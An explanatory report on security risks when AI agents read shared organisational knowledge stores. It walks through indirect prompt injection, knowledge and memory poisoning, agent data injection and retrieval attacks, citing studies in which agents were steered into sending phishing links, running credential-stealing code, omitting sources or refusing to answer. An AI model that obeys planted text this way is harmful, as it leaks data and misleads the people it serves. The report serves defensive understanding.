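# Security risks of AI agents in shared organisational knowledge systems

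## What is an AI agent in a shared knowledge system, and who might manipulate it?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can call tools, such as search, email or database queries, and take several steps on its own towards a given goal. Many organisations now connect agents to their shared knowledge systems, meaning the documents, messages, records and agent memories that many people or agents read and write. An agent can then find an old design decision, summarise a customer's history or write to the customer. It also reads whatever else is in those stores, and some of that text may come from someone who wants to mislead it.

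Prompt injection is the manipulation of a language model through the text it receives. In August 2026, for the third year running, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranked it first on its list of risks to applications built on language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP acknowledged that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent it, so few clear cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but a lack of recorded cases could never count as evidence against it.

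### How an agent answers a request

A hypothetical engineering firm of 200 people keeps its procedures and project notes on a wiki, its clients and contracts in a customer database, and its correspondence in staff mailboxes. The firm has one AI assistant, which reads all three and can send email. A project manager asks the assistant what delivery date the firm promised a client and tells it to email the client a confirmation.

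The program around the model adds other text to the manager's question, starting with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the firm or its software supplier wrote. A step called retrieval then selects stored passages relevant to the question, perhaps a wiki page about the project, the client's entry in the database and four emails. All of this goes into the context, which is all the text the model has before it when it produces its next output. That output may be an answer or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and what to do with it, for example a search of the manager's mailbox for messages about delivery. The program runs the search, adds the results to the context and calls the model again. After a few rounds, the model writes the confirmation, the program sends it, and the manager gets a reply.

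*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same cycle. An agent takes in instructions, gathers further context based on them, processes the results, may act, and returns a response. The project excludes systems that only retrieve passages and answer from them, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). That exclusion is sensible for access control but matters less for manipulation, since a RAG chatbot with no other tools can still give a false answer.

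Commercial products work in much the same way. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, is an assistant that people use inside programs such as Word and PowerPoint. According to Microsoft's documentation, it looks up material related to the user's prompt in the organisation's data, adds that material to the prompt, sends the enlarged prompt to the model, and returns the response to the user.

Each round of the loop can add text that the user did not write and may never have read. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that tool results typically go back into the context with no explicit label showing how much to trust them. At the invented firm, a stranger's email and the manager's own question end up in the same context.

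### Injection and poisoning

In direct prompt injection, the person using the agent types the manipulative text, as when an engineer at the firm tries to talk the assistant into opening salary records. In indirect prompt injection, the text sits in content that the agent reads while working for someone other than the attacker. For example, the engineer might ask for a summary of the morning's email, and one message might contain a passage meant for the assistant. The engineer is then a likely victim. According to NIST's (2025) classification of attacks on AI systems, a third party mounts the indirect attack, and in many cases it harms the system's own user.

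Definitions of "prompt injection" vary. The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term, complains that its meaning has drifted. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) reserves it for the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in one context. He calls it jailbreaking when a user directly tricks a model into an embarrassing output, and argues that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss both as the model vendor's problem. OWASP's much wider definition includes a legitimate user's input, even without malice, if it changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Two counts of "prompt injections" may therefore cover different things.

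Knowledge poisoning means planting false or manipulative content that stays in the store, so that later answers rely on it. The content need not include any instructions. If somebody changes a supplier's bank details on the firm's wiki, the assistant will repeat the wrong details to the next person who asks, while working exactly as designed. Memory poisoning means getting such content saved in an agent's long-term memory, the notes that some agents keep from one session to the next, where it affects later conversations.

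All of these terms depend on some view about whose instructions should take priority. Chu gives the usual order as the system's developer, the operator that deploys it, the user, and then the environment, which includes everything the agent reads while it works. In an indirect injection, text from the environment steers the agent as if it had come from a source with higher priority.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

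When an agent opens a customer record, it uses an account that has permission to do so. That account may belong to the person asking, to the agent itself, or to whoever built the agent. The choice of account largely determines how much someone who manipulates the agent can reach.

Microsoft states that Copilot can retrieve only what the signed-in user may already open. A junior engineer's question at the invented firm could therefore draw on the engineer's own mailbox but never on the managing director's. This works well against nosy colleagues but much less well against an outsider who plants text, because the agent reads that text while using somebody else's permissions. If the managing director asks for a summary and the agent reads the planted text, the outsider could exploit the managing director's access without having an account at the firm.

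Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that holds authority on one party's behalf and is tricked into using it for another. TechInformed reports that six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe such a scenario in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The agencies also warn that an agent with too many privileges can make a single compromise more damaging.

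Other agents have their own identity. In its guide to agent identities, Microsoft separates "assistive" agents, which act for a signed-in user, from "autonomous" ones, which run in the background on jobs such as watching network logs or carrying out scheduled maintenance. An autonomous agent can even have its own mailbox, calendar and documents. It can access whatever an administrator has granted it. An account that can only file invoices has less access than any employee's. But if the engineering firm gives its assistant an account that can read all 200 mailboxes, so that it can help anyone with anything, one deceptive email to the most junior employee could give an attacker a way into every mailbox.

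An agent that runs with its builder's permissions is the arrangement most likely to surprise an organisation. In a review of common misconfigurations in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents with little programming, Microsoft (2026) explains that if a tool runs on the credentials of the builder, or "maker", every user of the agent inherits the maker's permissions. A finance manager who builds an expenses agent and shares it with the whole company may also be sharing their access to the accounts.

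Copilot Studio connectors use the user's credentials by default, and a Microsoft security scan warns makers who switch to their own. Makers can still choose either option unless an administrator removes one. Removing the maker-credentials option breaks agents that run on a schedule, because no user is present to sign in.

Microsoft's misconfiguration review describes a help-desk agent that a support team member connects to a database of customer information. The team member lets people use it without signing in, assuming that only colleagues will have the link. Microsoft counts more than half of its ten listed risks in this one agent, and says that security teams rarely get any signal when someone creates one like it.

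OWASP calls the general fault excessive agency, meaning too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. It rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 list. In the announcement (OWASP, 2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, says that security must be based on the assumption that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and must include enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do.

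### Who can write to what the agent reads

An indirect attack requires a way to get text in front of the model. NIST calls this capability "resource control", the power to modify documents or web pages that a system will take in while running. It can be a very modest power. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, assume an attacker who cannot inspect the model, does not know the system prompt, and adds to the knowledge base only through legitimate channels such as product reviews, support tickets and indexed web pages. It therefore makes sense to sort attackers by where they can write. At the invented firm the picture would look something like this:

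| Attacker | Where they can write | Can they question the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Any staff mailbox, by sending an email; the customer database, if a public web form feeds it | Normally not |
| Guest or supplier | The same places, plus any folder the firm shares with them | Normally not |
| Malicious employee | The wiki, customer records, colleagues' mailboxes | Yes |
| Holder of a stolen account | Wherever the account's real owner can write | Yes |

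The outsider looks weakest but is in some ways the hardest to deal with, because a mailbox is meant to accept messages from strangers. An outsider can also plant text through a web contact form. That text becomes a field in a customer record, and may look like the firm's own data by the time the assistant retrieves it. Without access to the assistant, however, an outsider usually has no direct way to see whether the planted text had any effect.

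Organisations already place some trust in a supplier's files. Malicious files can come even from an honest supplier, because someone who has broken into its systems can also write to the shared folder. An employee has the widest choice of methods, including direct injection, and knows which wiki pages colleagues rely on. But most wikis record who changed what, and an employee who is caught could lose their job. An attacker using a stolen account has the employee's access without this deterrent, because the provenance (the record of where content came from and who could have changed it) points to an innocent person.

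Chu's threat model also includes attackers further up the supply chain, who tamper with a model, software package or tool before the organisation installs it. A malicious tool can carry hidden instructions in the description that the agent reads to learn what the tool does.

### What attackers want

Most of these people have one of four goals. The most obvious is theft of contracts, passwords, personal data or the contents of someone's inbox. Exfiltration is the specialist term for moving private data to a place where the attacker can read it.

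An attacker may instead want the agent to give false answers. NIST cites demonstrations in which planted text made systems summarise sources wrongly, repeat information chosen by the attacker, or leave out certain sources. Omissions are probably the hardest of these for a user to notice. An attacker may also want the agent to take unauthorised actions, such as sending a message, altering a record or deleting a file. NIST classes both false answers and hijacked actions as integrity violations, but the distinction matters to an organisation because taking away an agent's tools stops it from acting but not from giving false answers.

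The remaining aim is disruption. An attacker can plant text that makes an agent carry out long, pointless tasks or conclude that it isn't allowed to use its search tool. Chu considers attacks on availability rare because agents are seldom the main target of anyone trying to make a service unavailable.

### The three conditions for theft

Willison offers a test specifically for the risk of data theft, which requires no knowledge of how the model works. An agent is at risk when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send that data outside. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and identified it again in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025), in a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that has since been fixed.

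The conditions are easier to meet than they sound. Access to private data is usually the reason for having the agent. Connecting it to email brings in untrusted content, because anyone can write to the address. Willison points out that a tool can pass information to whoever runs a website without sending a message, by loading an image from the site or showing the user a link to click. Microsoft notes that when an agent can send email, the software may not determine the recipient and content until the moment of sending, so a successful injection could influence both.

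The engineering firm's assistant meets all three conditions even when it is set up correctly, because it reads client contracts, reads mail from strangers and sends mail. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid this combination entirely. To follow that advice, the firm would have to give up something it bought the assistant to do.

The test mainly concerns data theft, so an agent with one of the three removed can still be unsafe in other ways. Even if the assistant could not send data out by email or any other route, it could still give an engineer the wrong load limit for a beam because somebody had edited the wiki page.

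## Why can text in a document steer an agent?

A language model receives its instructions and the material it has to work on as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the engineering firm, the system prompt, the manager's question, the wiki page and the stranger's email all become parts of that sequence. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end and repeats this until it has produced an answer or a tool call. It has no separate component that identifies instructions and carries them out.

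### How a model comes to follow instructions

A model trained only to predict the next token does not reliably follow instructions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a simple sum and replies with another sum, as if continuing a worksheet. Early users got round this by writing their prompts as a dialogue, with labels for the user and the assistant. Developers later replaced these improvised labels with role markers, which software puts around each piece of text to show whether it comes from the system prompt, the user, the model or a tool. They also trained models to treat the user's text as commands and tool results as information.

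In April 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to rank the developer's rules above the user's requests, and both above text from third parties. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, calls such a ranking "a preference, not a partition". This seems right, because the role markers that label where each piece of text came from are only more tokens. They affect the output through patterns the model learned in training, and other cues in the text can outweigh them.

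Ye and colleagues tried to measure how much the role markers matter. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different markers and trained a simple classifier (a probe) to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the marker. The researchers then applied probes to 200 real conversations in each of four models. When they put users' messages in the marker for tool output, the probes still rated the text as 76–88% likely to be the user's and at most 20% likely to be a tool's. In these models, sounding like a user had more effect than the marker did.

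Position also mattered. The later a passage came in the context, the less it registered as part of the system prompt, even when the researchers inserted system markers. This may help explain why models follow long system prompts less reliably.

Attacks were also more likely to succeed when this misreading was stronger. The researchers made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send a private file to an outsider, keeping the request the same and varying the text around it. They grouped the attempts by how strongly the request registered as the user's, and the success rate rose from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. The surrounding text might have affected success in other ways too, but the relationship held when the researchers compared similar framings. The four models were of moderate size, with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the figures may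 not apply to the largest commercial models.

Ye and colleagues go further and argue that current models resist injections by recognising familiar attacks, not by tracking where text came from. If that is true, resistance to old attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. But the claim does not fit entirely with their own results, in which injections mostly failed when the model did not perceive the request as the user's. Some sense of who is speaking seems to help, even if an attacker can distort it.

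### From the user's prompt to other people's documents

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in material that the model will retrieve. They argued that retrieving outside material blurs the line between data and instructions, which lets someone with no access to an application affect its users.

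Researchers built test applications around GPT-4 and an older model, with mock tools for searching, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and saving notes. They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Planted text steered the models, and in most cases its influence lasted for the rest of the session. Bing Chat's filter stopped certain manipulations when a user typed them but missed them when they came from a web page. Planted text worked less well on Copilot, and had much less effect when it was inside a larger program.

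These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it would work. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, which raises the question of whether the usual remedy for code injection would help.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. Programs use the SQL language to send commands to many databases. Suppose the engineering firm's website lets clients look up a project by name, and its code inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the command does, and might get the whole client list.

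The reliable fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap for a value and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database uses that text only as a value, never as part of the command.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, its technical director for platforms research, warns against treating the two problems as alike. A database handles instructions and data differently, whereas inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prioritise instructions, or highlighting which passages are data, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

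A security team used to SQL may look for an equivalent fix, buy a product that claims to be one, and stop worrying. David C advises organisations to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of an attack, and to consider whether a language model suits the job if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. SQL injection is a discouraging precedent because attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL and few had protected themselves, and it took a decade of breaches to bring about better defaults.

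Ye and colleagues' probes could tell role markers apart, so the markers leave a trace inside the model, and it is slightly too strong to say that a model makes no distinction at all. But nothing ensures that this trace outweighs the rest of the text. Whether a different design or kind of training could ensure that is an open research question, so "may never" is a better summary than "cannot".

### The confused deputy

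The missing boundary matters more because the model has authority it could misuse. This authority can turn an agent into a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there. It also let each customer name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

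Hardy argues that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. From then on the compiler had authority from two sources, its owner and its user, and could not indicate which it was using. Hardy's preferred solution was a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A customer would have to supply a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing records would not have a capability for them.

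The engineering firm's assistant is in a similar position when it reads a stranger's email while holding a manager's permissions. If the email steers the assistant into opening a contract, the document store receives a valid request made on the manager's behalf. In a survey of 116 papers, Chu attributes every attack covered at the level of tool use to a single cause, "principal trust inversion". Only one person classified the attacks, so this is better evidence of how well the description fits them than of a general rule about such attacks.

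Tymshare's programmers could at least identify which part of the compiler wrote the statistics and which part wrote the customer's output. An agent has no separate part that could be given only the stranger's lesser authority, because the model produces each tool call from the whole context at once. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". The blog post also repeats the simple rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. The rule is sensible, but under it the firm's assistant could no longer open contracts once it had read a message from outside.

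### Planted data that gives no orders

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can confuse untrusted data with trusted data, as well as mistake data for instructions. For example, an email reaches the agent with a sender's address, which the mail system fills in, and a body, which the sender writes. The address is usually a reasonable basis for deciding whether to trust the body. But the model receives both as text, so it may mistake something in the body for information that the mail system supplied.

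Choi and colleagues formally distinguish instruction injection from agent data injection. The model receives an instruction I, trusted data T and untrusted data U, and the attacker can add content A only to U. The attack is an instruction injection if the model produces almost the same output as if A were part of I, and an agent data injection if it produces almost the same output as if A were part of T.

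At the engineering firm, a manager might ask the assistant to pay an invoice using the bank details in the finance director's latest email. If the assistant mistakes part of a stranger's message for an email from the director, it will follow the manager's request using the stranger's bank details.

The researchers found weaknesses of this kind in real products. Three web agents (Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser) could click a different button from the one they intended. Three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI) ran a command because they misattributed it to a project's maintainer, and accepted a code change without examining the real code. The coding agents asked the user for approval first, but their explanation was based on the same misreading. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports. Choi, in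 *Agent Data Injection*, adds that the attack on Claude in Chrome still worked with Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than any in the paper's experiments.

Choi and colleagues first tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by asking simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment, about structured records and web pages that contained planted data. The planted data misled the models in 31–43% of attack cases with records and 33–100% with web pages.

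They then tested a whole agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in simulated workplaces with email, a shared drive, team chat, banking and travel booking. They wrote 108 data attacks and compared them with 935 existing instruction attacks. With no added defence, 0.2% of the instruction attacks succeeded, against 49.1% of the data attacks. Most of the defences they added made only a partial difference to the second figure:

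| Added defence | What it does | Data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Input filter | Looks for injected instructions in incoming text | 50.0% |
| Output check | Uses a model to compare the agent's actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| Advance planning | Has the agent plan its steps before it reads outside content | 40.7% |
| Random labels | Adds unpredictable codes to the names of data fields | 28.7% |
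| Two models | Keeps raw outside text from the model that chooses actions | 25.0% |
| Rules on tool use | Blocks tool calls that break a written policy | 22.2% |
| Strict data-flow tracking | Follows data from its source and blocks unsafe uses | 0% |

The input filter flagged 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the 108 data attacks. This is expected, since its developers trained it to find commands and the data attacks contained none. The output check tests whether the agent is doing what the user requested, and during a data attack the agent still is, for example when it pays the invoice or applies the maintainer's fix. The check allowed 94 of the 108 data attacks and sent the other 14 for human review, but it gave the right reason for only one of those 14.

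The gap between 0.2% and 49.1% probably exaggerates how much more dangerous data attacks are in general. The instruction attacks came from an established public benchmark, and developers have had years to train against attacks like them, whereas the data attacks were new. Choi and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how the agent lays out its data. They give several ways to learn this, but they may be harder for an outsider to use on a company's private system.

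Even so, the result limits what a perfect boundary between instructions and data would achieve. It would stop the assistant from following orders in a stranger's email, but the assistant could still be wrong about who wrote a passage. The boundary also would not protect against lies, such as a false delivery date on a wiki page, even if the assistant correctly identified who wrote them. Parameterised queries have the same limitation, since a database that uses them will still store a false address.

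### How much follows from the missing boundary

If nothing inside the model forces it to ignore commands in a document, nobody can guarantee that it will ignore them. This does not mean that attacks will usually succeed. Nothing guarantees that employees will ignore fraudulent emails either, and how often they fall for one depends on their training and on the email.

GPT-5.2 had no such boundary in either agent test, yet it resisted nearly all of one set of attacks and about half of the other. Unpredictable field names cut the success rate of data attacks on structured records from 31–43% to at most 3% without any change to the models. Attack success rates can therefore fall a good deal while the underlying weakness remains, and they should be measured for each model, setting and type of attack.

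A low failure rate can be misleading when someone chooses the attacks. In the test of instruction injection, 0.2% means about two of the 935. If those two failures were random, an attacker would need many attempts to succeed once. If they reflect a consistent weakness, an attacker who finds one of them can reuse it against every organisation that runs the same agent.

The boundary is missing from the model, but the program around the model can still enforce limits. Strict data-flow tracking stopped all 108 data attacks. A looser setting of the same system let 23.1% through, which the researchers attributed to a bug in how it passed its labels along. Strict tracking also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it, from 86.5% to 36.5%.

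## How can one planted document affect everyone who asks?

A deceptive page in a shared store can affect anyone whose question leads the assistant to it, including people who have never opened the page, whereas a deceptive email mostly endangers its recipient. The retrieval step determines which questions lead the assistant to the page.

### How retrieval selects a passage

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual retrieval process. Software cuts the documents into chunks, and a neural network called an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. When somebody asks a question, the system turns the question into a vector too and looks for the chunks whose vectors are closest to it.

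A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a passage vector d, it is

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. Dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths makes the result depend only on their directions and keeps it between −1 and 1. If vectors had only two entries, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while a passage at (4, −3) would score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries.

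The system ranks the chunks by similarity and puts the top k (often five in experiments) into the context. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the best candidates. Many also combine vector search with ordinary text search, a hybrid approach that Mu and colleagues describe as mainstream.

With k = 5 and no reranker, a planted passage enters the context if it is more similar to the question than the fifth-best genuine passage is. The millions of lower-ranked passages make no difference.

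*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for an attack to succeed. The retriever must select the planted text (the retrieval condition), and the text must then lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition). In one test, the system retrieved planted texts every time, but the texts did not support a false answer, and the model gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of the questions.

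### Five texts among millions

Zou and colleagues used three public question-answering databases. They chose 100 factual questions for each, picked a wrong answer to every question, and planted five texts per question. Their simulated attacker could add texts but could not read the database or query the model. These are the shares of questions that received the attacker's answer:

| Database | Genuine passages | PaLM 2 (Google) | GPT-4 (OpenAI) |
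|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% | 93% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% | 92% |

A chatbot built on 21 million Wikipedia passages did no better, giving the attacker's answer to 94–100% of the questions.

Although the planted texts were only five among millions, they made up around 90% or more of the five passages the system retrieved for each question. The model therefore usually received little or nothing that contradicted them. The attack's success rate fell when the researchers retrieved more than five passages, which brought in genuine ones. It was also lower, at 52–72%, for an agent that could search several times before answering.

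Later work needed fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than existing attacks.

### A false report in a real product

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested Microsoft 365 Copilot on files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. The study's attacker is an employee who can share a file with colleagues but needs no access to their other files.

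In the researchers' main example, a saleswoman shared a false sales report that contradicted her manager's. The attack failed at first because, when the sales director asked about sales, Copilot presented both sets of figures with a link to each report, which would give most directors a reason to check. It worked once the researchers added instructions for Copilot to the text of the false report. Copilot then gave only the false figures, and further instructions made it leave out the link to its source. In another version, Copilot refused to answer questions on the subject, although the genuine report was still there.

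The researchers measured how long the false report took to change Copilot's answers, but did not report success rates. With 100 to 500 genuine documents on the subject, the answers changed about one to seven minutes after the false report appeared. The tests date from 2024, so the product may behave differently now.

Planted falsehoods worked well in PoisonedRAG, but a plain lie failed here, most likely because Copilot also had the true report in its context. If so, a subject is harder to poison when the engineering firm has several good pages on it than when it has none.

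### Getting past the retrieval barrier

Many studies of indirect prompt injection assume that the planted text is already in the model's context. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text would be retrieved. They used 11 public collections, each containing between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, and planted one document for each of 100 questions per collection.

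A plain command to give a fixed answer never ranked in the top five retrieval results. After the researchers tuned the text for retrieval, it ranked in the top five for nearly every question in most collections, and typically for more than 80% of questions in the harder ones. Tuning cost as little as $0.21 per question.

The plain command had nothing to do with the subject of any question, so a search for related passages was unlikely to retrieve it. A false page about the right subject is much more likely to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues also planted plain false statements with nothing added to help retrieval, and these still produced the attacker's answer to 57–100% of the questions, depending on the database. Retrieval is therefore a real barrier to unrelated commands, but it gives only weak protection against false statements about the subject of a question.

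The size of the collection did not visibly affect Chang and colleagues' results. How closely the genuine documents matched the question seems to have mattered more. In MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the question of 0.75 when the planted document was retrieved, and as much as 0.82 when it was not.

These findings depend on the attacker having access to the target's embedding model, or a good guess at it. Text tuned on one small open model reached the top five results of an OpenAI model for only 10% of questions, although text tuned on the OpenAI model averaged 74% across the models tested. The findings also come from tests of vector search alone, without hybrid search or reranking. If hybrid search is now mainstream, the near-perfect retrieval rates may be too high for many real systems.

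### False answers and hijacked actions

A planted document can cause an agent to give false answers even if the agent has no tools. If the agent can take actions, such as sending email, the document can also hijack those actions.

Chang and colleagues tested both in an email case study. They used one employee's mailbox from a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron, and ten questions about subjects that came up often in it. One was a request to summarise the steps for checking a deal and confirming it with a broker. The researchers planted only one email per question, although many genuine emails were also relevant. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, and could search the mailbox, look up contacts, send email and run code.

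The agents often reworded the question before searching, which made retrieval harder for the attacker. Even so, the best-matched version of the planted email reached the top five in at least 98% of runs. The table gives the success rates for that version, averaged over five repeats of the ten questions:

| What the planted email made the agent do | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
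| Send an email with a phishing link (a link to a deceptive site) | 84% | 74% |
| Copy the planted instructions into an outgoing email | 18% | 64% |
| Send a phishing link to all the user's contacts | 98% | 84% |
| Run code that steals login keys, as a single agent | 2% | 22% |
| Run the same kind of code, as a team of agents | 80% | 36% |

GPT-4o almost never ran the malicious code when it worked alone, but did so in 80% of runs as part of a team. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent running the code received only a request from a trusted agent, and never the email or the user's question. The researchers also adapted the planted text for the team, which may explain part of the difference. Still, an organisation that has tested one agent should be careful about assuming that a group of them will be as safe.

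The low figures for fixed answers don't show that false answers are equally hard to produce. The email tried to force a set phrase in reply to questions that called for a summary, and that is a much odder response from a model than a wrong date or price. In a separate test without tools, Chang and colleagues planted one document to make 11 open models answer "Yes" to whatever the user asked. It worked for most models in nearly all the collections.

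Taking away the agent's email and code tools would prevent every outcome in the table except the fixed answer. Newer models may also be better at avoiding the other outcomes, since they resist familiar planted commands more reliably. GPT-5.2 resisted nearly all of the instruction attacks that Choi and colleagues tried. Neither removing the tools nor using a newer model would help much against a believable false page that gives no commands.

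### How many people one page could reach

Suppose the 200 people at the engineering firm each ask the assistant 25 questions a week, or 5,000 in total, and somebody plants a page of false guidance. Suppose also that retrieval selects the page for 2% of questions, and the assistant relies on it in 10% of those cases.

- Exposures: 5,000 × 0.02 = 100 a week
- False answers: 100 × 0.10 = 10 a week

These rates are illustrative, and no study has measured them in a company. The experiments do give some idea of what they depend on.

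The 2% depends mainly on how many people ask about the subject. Researchers who report retrieval rates near 100% chose the questions in advance, so their figures apply only when somebody asks one of those questions. The exact wording of the question matters less. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 87%.

The 10% rate could be lower if the assistant also reads the firm's genuine pages on the subject, and far higher if the false page is the only one. At 90%, which is close to the PoisonedRAG results, the same page would produce 90 false answers a week.

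The attacker plants the page once, and the false answers continue every week until somebody removes it. Each false answer is also a chance for somebody to notice, so an obvious error would probably not last long, though a slightly wrong figure might.

### What survives deletion

Deleting the page may not end the problem immediately. Retrieval normally searches an index, a prepared copy of the stored text and its vectors, and the index can lag behind the documents.

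RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured this lag in Copilot. Copilot went on using a malicious document's content for about 42 seconds after they deleted the document, and for about 74 seconds when they removed the false text but kept the file. The equivalent times for harmless documents were 164 and 183 seconds. During the lag, Copilot could still cite the deleted document, but the link was dead, so the director would have a false answer and no way to inspect the report behind it.

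A lag of one to three minutes gives an attacker a fairly small opportunity, but other systems may update their indexes less often. The lag can also expose secrets. If a manager shares a confidential file by mistake and quickly withdraws it, the assistant may still have a copy.

False content can last much longer if somebody copies it. Suppose a project manager pastes the assistant's false answer into a new report. The attacker can then delete the original page, and the claim will remain in a report by an honest, well-known author. The assistant can retrieve that report the next time somebody asks. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe this chain but do not measure how often it would happen. Summaries and saved agent memories could preserve a false claim similarly.

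To clean up properly, the firm would have to refresh the index and find every document that repeats the claim. That is very difficult unless it has kept a record of which passages the assistant used in each answer.

### Protecting the store itself

Researchers have paid little attention to protecting the store. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 studies. Of the 64 mainly about attacks, 42 covered attacks that begin by poisoning the store, while only four of the 56 mainly about defences covered ones that act on the store itself. The gap is large, but the exact ratio means little because experts chose nearly all the studies from 552 eligible ones.

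The most direct protection is to control who can edit documents. The firm could let only the finance team edit the page of suppliers' bank details, and require a second person to approve each change. This would stop a guest or a junior engineer from altering the page. It would not prevent attacks through strangers' emails, and would do little against an attacker who has stolen a finance account.

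Provenance helps people judge a passage and trace an error. Xu and colleagues list two systems that use it. D-RAG combines it with access control, and Proof-Carrying Answers uses cryptography to link an answer to its evidence. The other two defences, RAG-Forensics and *Who Taught the Lie?*, trace a bad answer back to the passages that caused it. This would make cleanup much easier, but somebody must first notice that the answer is bad, and none of these defences can establish that a passage is true.

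Another approach is to search the store for suspicious documents. Xu and colleagues point out that planted text is increasingly fluent and fits in with its surroundings, which weakens defences that look for something odd in a passage. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, look at the relationships between documents instead. An attacker who plants five texts to answer one question tends to produce five very similar texts, and CleanBase searches for such clusters in three steps:

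1. It turns every document into a vector and links each one to its ten most similar documents.
2. It calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the similarities in a random half of these links. It then keeps only links whose similarity is above μ + 2.5σ, meaning unusually close pairs.
3. It flags any group of at least three documents in which every document is linked to every other, and removes them before anyone uses the store.

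Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase on six databases of 5,183 to 5.4 million documents, against nine attacks. It cut average attack success from about 70% to 9%, and the success of a PoisonedRAG attack on HotpotQA from 97% to 6%. Two existing detectors that examine documents one at a time did worse. PromptGuard wrongly flagged 28% of harmless documents on average, and DataSentinel missed 98% of the texts from the same PoisonedRAG attack. TrustRAG, which filters passages after retrieval, cut attack success about as much as CleanBase. But it lowered the average score for ordinary answers from 74.7 to 69.0 and more than doubled the time per question, while CleanBase left the score almost unchanged.

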